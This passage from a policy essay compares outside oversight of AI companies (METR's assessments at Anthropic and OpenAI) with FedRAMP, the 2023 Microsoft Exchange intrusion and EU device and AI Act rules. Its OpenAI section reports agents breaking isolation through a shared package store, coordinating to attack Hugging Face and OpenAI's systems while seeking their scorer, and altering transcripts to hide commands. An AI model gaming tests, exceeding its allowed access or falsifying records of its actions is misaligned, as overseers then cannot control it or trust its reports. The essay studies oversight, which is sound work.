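A figure just under two was therefore defensible, but the public version was wrong to omit how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was about it. Only someone who could read both versions could have discovered this, which is a good argument for organisational assessment. However, METR did not publish its review until 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models it discussed. Gomez and colleagues cite a pace of about one major model every 110 days, so a new one could have arrived in the meantime.

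### The missing evidence

Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that could help other AI developers move faster.

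Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

The problem is worse because, as METR acknowledged, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another competent team might have reached a different answer from the same documents, so readers can't trust one team's interpretation as easily as they could if the evidence were clear. Cotra's warning about audits that publish conclusions without evidence applies here, even though METR was open about what was missing.

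Chiodo told Krywko in September that a company which reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expected redactions to depend more on politics and commerce than on technical questions. The November report partly supports them, because Anthropic's commercial interests determined how much readers could check. But METR still told the public that Anthropic had understated the acceleration, a finding that a company would want to hide. A second evaluator with access to the same private evidence could check METR's interpretation without publishing the details.

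### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation at OpenAI was closer to an event-triggered review. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. Agents looking for a way to cheat found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages, and they used it as an unauthorised message board.

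About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board, and roughly 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking for information about the program that would score their work. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company had not intended to release.

Two METR employees, Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July. OpenAI asked them back for two days in early August to clear up questions about the data and run more experiments, and for two more in mid-August to study a fuller set of records.

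The extra visits corrected at least one basic misunderstanding. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually the name of an agent that had organised hundreds of others. If they had stopped after two days, they might have misunderstood how the agents worked together.

OpenAI gave the assessors the contents of the message board and more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. But according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, they could not send questions to the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, so they could not rerun a situation with one detail changed to see what had caused the behaviour. A small part of the agents' communication was also missing from the records.

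OpenAI also set the scope. It covered 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI had not known its agents were hacking Hugging Face. The investigation described the agents in detail but included little about the organisation, so outsiders had to rely mainly on OpenAI to find out why its safeguards had failed and whether the repairs would work.

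### When AI agents read the evidence

The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts. Even at an hour each, three people would have needed about 54 eight-hour days to read them all. The investigators instead gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

The AI classifier was so bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scoring program from attempts to alter the logs that the investigators combined the two categories. Other errors could be harder to notice. If a classifier regularly mistakes one kind of message for another, a larger sample won't correct the error. The classifier may also miss a rare message that matters more than thousands of ordinary ones. The investigators' estimate that about 60% of the board's messages were about the attack when it was at its height is therefore less certain than a count by people would be.

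The agents had also tampered with the evidence. They found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained such a substitution. All the cases it found were small, but an AI reader that trusted the transcripts could have repeated a false account. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the investigation, so they presumably did some of the reading.

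An outside auditor could reduce these problems by having people check a random sample of the AI's classifications and by comparing transcripts with logs that the agents could not edit. The comparison would require infrastructure access that METR did not have.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The private version contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR said that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers could check more of this investigation than of the later one at Anthropic.

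### The dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator depends on employees willing to talk to it. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter a week later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

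Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives both accounts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR, but had given no details. He said talking to METR was his job. The letter said that Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three also feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly.

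OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. The company called the violations a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. A company can have legitimate reasons to dismiss someone who shares secrets, even with a safety organisation, and it may be unable to describe those secrets in public. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be warier of evaluators. OpenAI's cooperation with METR continued. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, though the work may have been done before the dismissals.

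Clear rules would protect both the company and the evaluators. Before an assessment starts, the company could tell staff in writing what they may share with evaluators, who can settle doubtful cases, and how to talk to evaluators without a manager present. Evaluators could then treat a late change to those rules as a finding.

### Seven design choices

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, written in September 2026, draws on experience from the first assessments to list seven questions for companies and evaluators to settle. The table compares its recommendations with the terms of the OpenAI investigation.

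| Question | Recommendation | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and model alignment | Agents' behaviour in one incident |
| How should they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents, with access like that of internal risk assessors | Transcripts, messages and staff, but no queries to the main model |
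| How long should it last? | Continuously | Two days, later extended to six |
| When should it happen? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or material changes | After an incident, by invitation |
| What terms should apply? | Access, security, independence and legal protection agreed in advance | No payment; OpenAI set the scope |
| What should the public learn? | A detailed report at least every three months | A 91-page report, subject to redaction |
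| Who should hear about serious problems? | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body; eventually the government | OpenAI received a private report |

Under the recommendations, a company could refuse a request for information only for a specific reason, which it would have to explain to the evaluator. The company would also publish its response to each report and its progress on fixing problems. Evaluators would control the text of their reports and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions.

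Continuous access has practical advantages over repeated visits. Evaluators can follow up an unexpected finding, notice when a safeguard changes, and check later whether a repair still works. They also learn before an emergency how the company's systems are organised. At OpenAI, the investigators had to learn during the investigation what names and datasets meant, and they made two of their three visits partly to ask questions about the data.

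Quarterly reports would give the public regular information without requiring evaluators to publish every result immediately. Three months is long compared with the pace of some changes, so the paper includes a route for raising serious findings with senior staff and the board before the next report. Where a company can't yet host evaluators continuously, the paper recommends periodic visits with follow-up after major events, but only as a temporary arrangement.

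According to the paper, companies also risk evaluators seeing trade secrets unrelated to their work or discovering misconduct that creates legal problems. Companies can supervise evaluators, keep them away from unrelated projects, restrict what they take off the premises, and require a waiting period before they work for a competitor. But too much supervision would defeat the purpose of the assessment, because employees are unlikely to speak freely to an evaluator whose movements the company records.

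### Whether evaluators can stay independent

Chiodo objects to embedding because, he told Krywko, auditors who get a badge and a desk and join the staff for drinks on Friday find it difficult to criticise people who have almost become friends. This is the mechanism behind Edwards's warning about cultural capture. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests having colleagues outside the company review the work, which would help if those colleagues can see the evidence as well as the draft report.

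METR acknowledged another pressure in its OpenAI report. It said that it depends on good working relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected some of its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stood by its conclusions. An organisation can feel this pressure even if it takes no money from the company and none of its staff have friends there.

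METR's record suggests that the pressure has not silenced it. It rejected Anthropic's evidence in May and criticised the company's public report in November. But outsiders see only the criticisms METR published, and cannot know which ones it softened. METR took a good precaution by publishing the first draft of its May review, so that readers could compare it with the revised version.

Financial dependence is a smaller problem for METR than for an auditor paid by the companies it audits. In August 2026, METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. The free credits it received from OpenAI were worth less than 1% of that. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate. Even with donor funding, METR still needs companies' permission to do much of its work.

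Staffing limits what even an independent team can find. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role that has no counterpart. Six people cannot cover every role at a company the size of Anthropic. The November assessment took about 27 person-weeks and studied one subject. At that rate, six people working on nothing else could study about 11 subjects a year, and none of them would be free for an emergency. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the rising cost of computing power were already straining outside evaluators.

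METR has focused on a few important questions instead of covering the whole company. That is sensible for a small team, but METR's silence about a subject does not mean it approves. Bringing in several organisations, such as SecureBio for biological risks, would widen the coverage. Somebody would then have to combine their findings, a job Brundage and colleagues give to a lead auditor.

The company's power to end the arrangement is the hardest problem to solve by contract. Amodei and Altman made their commitments voluntarily. Anthropic could refuse individual requests during METR's assessment, and OpenAI decided which days and subjects to include. A company might also have a good reason to withdraw access, such as concern about the auditor's security. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though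 it believes they got no sensitive information.

A company that has publicly promised access would find it embarrassing to withdraw, and one that has agreed on access in advance would find it harder to refuse quietly. But neither commitment gives the evaluator a right to stay, whereas the NRC could keep inspectors at Davis-Besse even if FirstEnergy disliked their findings. A living audit could list continued access as a condition of the certificate, so that any loss of access would at least be visible.

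## Automated checks between yearly assessments in US government cloud security

Unlike METR, which needs AI companies' permission, the US government can make outside checks a condition of buying cloud services. It does this through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), set up in 2011 so agencies could share one security review of a service instead of doing their own.

FedRAMP combines yearly assessments, frequent automated scans and notice of significant changes. These roughly match the three speeds that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI. FedRAMP has also had serious failures over its years of operation.

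### How a service keeps its approval

Most approved services still follow older rules called Rev5. An outside assessor tests the service against several hundred security requirements, such as encrypting data and limiting who can log in, and returns every year. Between visits, according to FedRAMP, the provider scans its operating systems, databases, web applications and settings at least monthly. It shares the results and an updated list of open faults, with dates for fixing them, with FedRAMP and its agency customers. It must also give notice of significant changes, such as a move to a new database, and an assessor may have to test the new part.

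A typical scanner compares the software on each machine with a public catalogue of known faults. If the catalogue lists a fault in version 2.3 of a component and version 2.4 fixes it, two scanners should agree on which machines have the fault, and operators know to install version 2.4.

FedRAMP has decided that monthly scans are not enough. *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), a law firm's summary, reports that FedRAMP criticised its own "continuous monitoring" as little more than periodic scanning. In a June notice, FedRAMP (2026) made new rules on finding and fixing faults mandatory from 7 December 2026. It had planned to wait until June 2027, but moved the date forward after the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered agencies to deal with dangerous faults sooner.

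The new rules, in FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), define a fault much more broadly. An out-of-date statement in the provider's security documents counts, and so does a breakdown in the scanning. How quickly the provider should act depends on how much harm the fault could do to agencies, whether an attacker could probably use it, and whether it is reachable from the internet. These are the times for Class C, the second highest of four classes and the closest to the old "moderate" level.

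| Possible harm to agencies | Probably usable by an attacker, reachable from the internet | Probably usable, not reachable | Probably not usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (worst) | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| 4 | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| 3 | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |
| 2 | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |

The provider can meet these times by reducing the risk without removing the fault. The times are recommendations ("should", not "must"), and they start once the provider has evaluated the fault. Because the provider does the evaluation, it could get more time by giving a fault a milder rating. An outside assessor would therefore need to check a sample of the ratings as well as the repair dates.

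### One year for an invented provider

Under FedRAMP's newest scheme, 20x, a company that sells agencies a cloud service with a Class C certificate must check its machines at least every three days and its procedures at least every three months.

| Date | What happens | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | The outside assessor finishes the yearly assessment and reports six faults | It fixes four and sets dates for the other two |
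| 3 February | A researcher publishes a hole in a component the service uses | A check finds it on 5 February; engineers rate the harm as 4 and install the repair on 8 February |
| 31 March | The quarterly check of procedures finds that the emergency contact left in February | It corrects the document |
| 14 May | An engineer accidentally opens a private storage area to the internet | A check finds the wrong setting on 16 May, and engineers close the area that day |
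| 20 August | The company moves to a new database | It notifies the agencies and runs automatic checks on a sample of the new machines |
| 9 October | Staff notice that the scanner stopped working a week ago | It treats the gap as a fault, repairs the scanner and looks for anything it missed |
| 10 January | The assessor returns | It shows the assessor the year's checks and repairs |

If a fault appears at a random time, monthly scans find it after about 15 days on average, while checks every three days find it after a day and a half. The storage area could have stayed open for weeks under the old schedule.

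However, FedRAMP describes a move to less frequent regular reporting to agencies, from monthly submissions to shared reports and reviews every three months. This saves agencies from reading large numbers of scan results, but it also makes them rely more on the provider to act on what its checks find.

The yearly assessment covers less than a living audit's review of the organisation. An assessor may interview staff about how a security control works, but the invented company could pass every check in the table even if its managers routinely put new features ahead of security.

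### Evidence that software can read

FedRAMP announced 20x in March 2025. Under 20x, a provider reports on Key Security Indicators, which measure whether a protection works, instead of describing its security in long documents as it does under the older rules.

For example, a rule might require all staff to use a second proof of identity when they log in. In the older kind of package, a company might write a paragraph about its login policy. With machine-readable evidence, a program could query the login system every morning and record that 411 of 412 accounts complied. Other software could compare this with the previous day's record and raise an alert about the one exception. FedRAMP also publishes templates that specify what a file must contain, so a program can reject an incomplete file without a person reading it.

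A correctly formatted file can still be false or incomplete. If the company's program skips a server, for example, the evidence will still look complete. Assessors are therefore supposed to spend less time on static documents and more on testing the processes that produce the evidence. FedRAMP also strongly discourages companies from running separate checks just for compliance, unless the data come straight from the teams that maintain the service. According to Coalfire's *FedRAMP NTC 0014 new rules new expectations for cloud service providers*, some critics fear that companies will race to satisfy the automation and reporting rules without improving security. Coalfire sells security assessments, so it has a commercial interest in how the rules develop.

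In 2025 FedRAMP sent providers messages about an emergency directive from CISA, but the messages systematically failed to arrive because companies had neglected their inboxes and ticketing systems. FedRAMP (2026) now requires providers to receive and deal with such messages, and it sends test messages every quarter. A living audit would need similar regular tests to check that someone at the company reads its alerts.

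20x is still small. FedRAMP reports that the first pilot produced an initial 12 approvals from 26 submissions, and the second 8 from 14. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that, as of early November 2026, the AI search company Perplexity had just become the first to get a full Class C certificate under 20x, and seven products had certificates in the entry-level Class A. Others, including ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government, held pilot certificates. Nearly 100 products had started the process, including some from Anthropic. It is too early to tell whether 20x catches more faults than the older rules.

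FedRAMP has also introduced something close to live certification. According to FedRAMP's log of changes, its public marketplace has shown since July 2026 which certified services are under a corrective action plan, and each product page shows the product's certification history. Providers that miss the December deadline for the new fault rules can keep their certificates under such a plan until 7 March 2027. FedRAMP says it will revoke the certificates after that date.

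### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023 hackers broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, traced the attack to Storm-0558, a group linked to the Chinese government. The hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

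Storm-0558 got into accounts without passwords by forging login tokens. When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key, and the email service checks the signature. The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. It belonged to the system for consumer accounts and should not have worked for government or business email, but a flaw in how Exchange Online checked tokens allowed it to. Together, the key and the flaw let the hackers open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

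Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but had not done so. When the board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had stolen it.

### Why the State Department noticed

State Department analysts spotted unusual access to the department's email on 15 June 2023. The next day, a rule they had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi" raised several alerts. The rule used a log of each time a program opened items in a mailbox, and it raised an alert when the pattern differed from normal.

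The rule worked even though the analysts knew nothing about the stolen key. CISA later concluded that the hackers could not have read the mail without leaving entries in this log. The department had also been investigating odd access to its mailboxes for three years, so it knew which programs usually opened them.

Human judgement mattered too, because the analysts investigated even though the activity could have been innocent and the rule had given false alarms before. They contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten more days to discover that the hackers were signing their own tokens.

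The Commerce Department had no such rule. Hackers first got into its email on 6 June, but it did not find out until Microsoft told it on 23 June. At State, the known access to mailboxes began on 13 June, two days before analysts there noticed something wrong. The log was part of a more expensive licence that few victims had bought, and Microsoft could not supply Commerce with entries from before the log was switched on. The board recommended that cloud companies give customers such logs free of charge and keep them for at least six months.

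### What the board found at Microsoft

The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". Its best evidence was Microsoft's decision to stop replacing the signing keys for consumer accounts. The company had replaced them infrequently and by hand until this work contributed to a major outage in 2021. It had not yet built an automatic replacement system, and it had no alerts to warn the responsible teams about aging keys. As a result, the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

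The board found that Microsoft lacked protections its competitors had. Other cloud companies had strengthened their identity systems after a 2009 attack that also hit Google. Google, for example, began to rely as far as possible on tokens that it records in a database when it issues them, so it can recognise forgeries. Microsoft had also let an engineer from a newly acquired company connect a compromised laptop to its network in 2021, and it learned of the 2023 intrusion from a customer.

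Microsoft's public statements also counted against it. In September 2023 it said the hackers had probably got the key from a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realised it had no evidence that any such file contained the key, and told the board so in November. But it did not correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions. In the meantime, customers had reason to think Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw.

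The board's method differed from the culture reviews at Boeing and in nuclear power. The board used information from 20 organisations and Microsoft's briefings and written answers, and it reports no survey of Microsoft's staff. It inferred the culture from a series of decisions, after an attack that made bad decisions easy to recognise. One of its seven reasons was that Microsoft's products are so important that the company must meet the highest standards. That justifies expecting more of Microsoft, but it isn't evidence of how people there behave.

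Still, Microsoft had decided to stop replacing keys two years before the attack, and an assessor could have found this out by asking when the keys were last changed. A simple program could also have flagged any key older than a year, but Microsoft had not given this check enough priority.

### Which approvals the email service held

Microsoft sells separate government versions of its online office software, and the board did not specify which version each agency used. The standard one, Government Community Cloud, had held a FedRAMP approval at the moderate level since 20 November 2014, according to FedRAMP's *Microsoft 365 Government Community Cloud & Supporting Services*. Federal Times' *Microsoft 365 first cloud email to gain FedRAMP approval* (2014) reports that it was the first cloud email service to get one. ExecutiveBiz's *Microsoft Obtains FedRAMP Authorization to Deploy Office 365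 at HHS* (2014) says the approval covered the government version of Exchange Online and followed an assessment by an outside firm, Dynamic Research Corp. By mid-2023 the service had been on FedRAMP's yearly assessment schedule for more than eight years.

An assessor could have followed the requirements carefully and still missed the problem. The board found that government security rules did not consistently require good practice in managing keys or issuing tokens. The stolen key also belonged to the consumer system, and the board did not report whether any FedRAMP assessor had examined it. A scanner looking for catalogued faults would not have found the flaw in the token check, because nobody had discovered it yet. Under the 2026 rules, an overdue key might count as a fault if Microsoft had committed in its documents to replacing it, but only if someone had checked.

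The board also wanted FedRAMP to re-examine older approvals periodically and to create special reviews triggered by serious events. In these reviews, government experts would be able to recommend improvements and influence whether a service kept its approval.

The version for more sensitive data, GCC High, did not have full FedRAMP approval in 2023. According to a ProPublica investigation, FedRAMP began reviewing it in 2020 and asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers. FedRAMP started with Exchange Online but never got the detail it wanted. A former reviewer said that two outside assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, which Microsoft was paying, privately told FedRAMP that they could not get enough information from the company. Kratos says it stands by its official assessment. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had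 no standard for the diagrams.

FedRAMP approved GCC High in late 2024 with a warning to agencies, although its reviewers still lacked confidence in the evidence. Agencies had been allowed to use the service during the review, and by then it was widely used across Washington. An AI auditor could face the same pressure if thousands of businesses already depend on a model. Downgrading the model's certificate would disrupt those businesses, so the auditor may settle for a warning. FedRAMP has threatened to revoke certificates in March 2027, and the threat will be more credible if FedRAMP revokes the certificate of a widely used service.

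### What carries over to AI companies

FedRAMP's automated checks work best where people agree on what counts as a fault. For example, a component either has a repair or lacks it. AI behaviour has no agreed list of faults, and even Astra's undisclosed use of a chess program was open to more than one reading. An AI auditor could therefore copy FedRAMP's schedule much more easily than its list of faults.

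The strongest reply is that many AI safeguards are ordinary security controls with clear definitions. A program can check who is able to copy a model's weights, how old the signing keys are, whether logging is on, and whether every server has the approved filter settings. The first two conditions of the invented AI certificate, on the model version and the safety settings, are of this kind. FedRAMP already certifies AI products, so this part of a living audit could build on an existing programme.

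A FedRAMP certificate covers a service that agencies use, such as Perplexity's enterprise product, and may not cover the research systems where a company trains and tests unreleased models. Correct settings also don't guarantee correct behaviour, as the invented AI example showed when the filter timed out.

A business could adapt the State Department's rule to monitor AI agents without a complete definition of bad behaviour. It would log which files, tools and accounts its agents normally use and investigate when the pattern changes. An alert about unusual activity might have drawn attention to the agent in Gray Swan's test that deleted another team's files, even if nobody had banned deleting them. This monitoring would miss harm that looks like normal work, such as a dishonest summary, and each new model might cause false alarms by changing the pattern in harmless ways. The business would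 also need detailed logs from the AI provider and someone with time to read the alerts.

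## Monitoring after sale in European law, from breast implants to AI

FedRAMP binds only suppliers to the US government, but the European Union (EU) sets legal conditions for every company that sells certain products there. Its rules for medical devices have combined outside audits with reports from doctors since the 1990s, but a French maker of breast implants evaded the rules for about nine years. The EU then tightened them, and its AI Act of 2024 uses many of the same parts.

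### The implants that passed their audits

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold hundreds of thousands of breast implants worldwide. Under EU law it needed a certificate from a notified body, a firm that a national government has approved to assess products. The manufacturer chooses and pays this firm, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company.

*Situation Update on Checking Procedures Performed by the Health Authorities* (2012), by the French medical products agency (Afssaps) and the health ministry, explains how the checks worked. The notified body checked the product's design documents and the manufacturer's quality system, then returned for an audit about once a year. The manufacturer had to declare any change in advance, including a change of raw material. Afssaps' *Silicone filled breast implants manufactured by Poly Implant Prosthese (PIP)* (2010) states that most of the implants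 PIP had made since 2001 contained a different silicone gel from the one in its file.

Surgeons' reports, rather than audits, led to the discovery. The agency received 5 reports of ruptured PIP implants in 2007, 21 in 2008 and 32 in 2009, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'Afssaps doit parer aux attaques*. After several fruitless exchanges with the company, the agency inspected PIP from 16 to 18 March 2010. On the second day an inspector happened to see barrels of Silopren, a silicone oil not authorised for medical use. PIP expected him at another site, but he returned unannounced to the first and uncovered the fraud. The agency suspended the implants on 29 March.

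It could have acted earlier. If each rupture report had been equally likely to fall in either year, a split as uneven as 5 and 21 would occur by chance about once in 400 times. The count for 2008 was therefore suspicious more than a year before the inspection, although older implants or higher sales could also have raised it.

The reports also greatly understated the problem. After the withdrawal, there were 212 reports in 2010 and about 300 in the first three months of 2011. A member of the French parliament complained of extraordinary under-reporting. Like users' complaints about ChatGPT and Claude in 2025, the surgeons' reports were good evidence of a problem but a poor measure of its size.

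### Why the auditors missed the fraud

In a 2017 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice recorded that TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. TÜV did not inspect PIP's business records or order tests of the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that his staff hid the evidence before TÜV arrived.

Surprise visits would have made the fraud harder, but the auditors also checked the wrong thing. They checked whether PIP had a sound system for making the implant described in its documents, which listed the approved gel. Comparing the gel PIP bought with the implants it sold might have exposed the fraud even on an announced visit.

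The law also did not bring the audits and the rupture reports together. The notified body sent its audit report to the manufacturer, and the agency got a copy only if it asked. The Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, but had to take all necessary steps if it had evidence that a device might not comply. An auditor who never sees the incident reports is unlikely to have such evidence.

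French courts disagreed about TÜV's responsibility. FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* reports a decision in TÜV's favour, but the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in 2021.

### What Europe changed

Notified bodies could make unannounced visits before the scandal but did not do so routinely. In 2013 the European Commission recommended at least one every three years. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires unannounced visits, but only one every five years. Notified bodies must also carry out a surveillance audit at least once a year. For the riskiest devices, they test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities a manufacturer bought match those in its finished products.

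That last check would have directly addressed PIP's fraud. An AI auditor could similarly compare the computing power a company paid for with the training runs and services it declared. A large difference would need an explanation, though it would not prove that the company had trained a secret model.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to write periodic safety reports, every year for higher-risk devices. The reports combine complaints, incidents, sales figures and conclusions about whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. For implants, the notified body must review each report. Before the next visit, the auditor therefore sees evidence from use, which TÜV had no routine way to get.

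These gains may not last, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform to reduce the burden on device makers. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* warns that it would largely abolish unannounced audits. The association has a commercial interest because it represents firms that sell such audits, but the PIP case supports its argument. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal.

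### The same parts in the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules for AI products cover high-risk systems. These include safety components of regulated products, as well as systems used for recruitment, credit scoring and sorting emergency patients. The provider, which sells the system under its own name, has most of the duties. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or an employer.

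Article 72 requires the provider to have a post-market monitoring plan and to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The Act does not set a minimum number of tests or an interval between them. The Commission was supposed to impose a common template for the plans, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers can now fit the plan to their product more easily, but authorities will find it harder to compare plans.

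Article 73 covers serious incidents. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, defines a serious incident as a fault or incident that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss does not count, and a gradual decline in accuracy counts only once it leads to one of these outcomes.

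According to Bluenote Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents*, the provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link to its AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for the most disruptive incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should help authorities find harmful patterns. PIP's rupture reports had the same purpose, and AI incident reports share their weakness, because someone has to suspect the product before anyone files a report.

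Annex VII provides for an outside audit by a notified body, which examines the AI system's technical documentation and the provider's quality system, meaning its written procedures for designing, testing, changing and monitoring the product. After issuing a certificate, the notified body carries out "periodic audits" and may test the AI system again. Annex VII does not set how often these audits take place or require surprise visits.

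Certificates last at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for other high-risk systems. A "substantial modification", the Act's version of a material change, requires a new assessment sooner. It is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A provider can therefore avoid some new assessments by describing many future changes in advance. That is reasonable if the notified body has examined those changes, but a provider that assesses its own system decides for itself which changes need no new assessment.

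| Check | Implants | High-risk AI with a notified body | High-risk AI without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's monitoring | Continuous | Continuous | Continuous |
| Regular safety report | Every year, reviewed by the notified body | Not required by the AI Act | Not required by the AI Act |
| Usual limit for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| Outside audit | At least every year | "Periodic" | None |
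| Surprise visit | At least every five years | Not required by the AI Act | None |

### Most high-risk systems have no outside auditor

The last column describes most kinds of high-risk AI. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of use, including education, employment, essential services and policing. Only biometrics, such as face recognition, can require a notified body, and even then a provider that fully applies official European standards may assess itself. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants checks its own product, declares that it complies and then monitors it.

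Outside auditors therefore often never review a company's monitoring. If the recruitment software begins to reject more women after an update, the company's monitoring might reveal the change, but no outside auditor will ask whether the company looked for it. National authorities can demand documents and investigate, but they are likely to start with companies they have received reports about, as the French agency did before 2010.

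Self-assessment has a practical justification. Notified bodies have little experience with AI, and compulsory audits for every recruitment tool could cause long delays or produce superficial checks. But the Act could have required outside audits of a random sample. That would have needed fewer auditors and still given every provider a reason to keep honest records.

AI in medical devices is an important exception. If device law already requires a notified body, that body must also check the AI requirements, and the 2026 amendments make clear that Annex VII's periodic audits apply. But the Commission's proposed reform of device law would change this too, by moving medical devices to Section B of the Act's product list in Annex I (LexisNexis, *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden*, 2025). Most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to products in that section.

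### When the rules apply

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, attributes the latest delay partly to missing technical standards. By then the European standards bodies had published one standard for high-risk AI, which covers quality systems. These are the dates as of December 2026.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
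| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The amendments did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73, so both articles began to apply in August 2026. They have little practical effect yet, because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until the later dates. A system already on sale by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

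### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have separate duties as providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under the Act, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to be in this category. Providers must evaluate these models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

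The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these short requirements into detailed commitments. Its safety and security chapter focuses on four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

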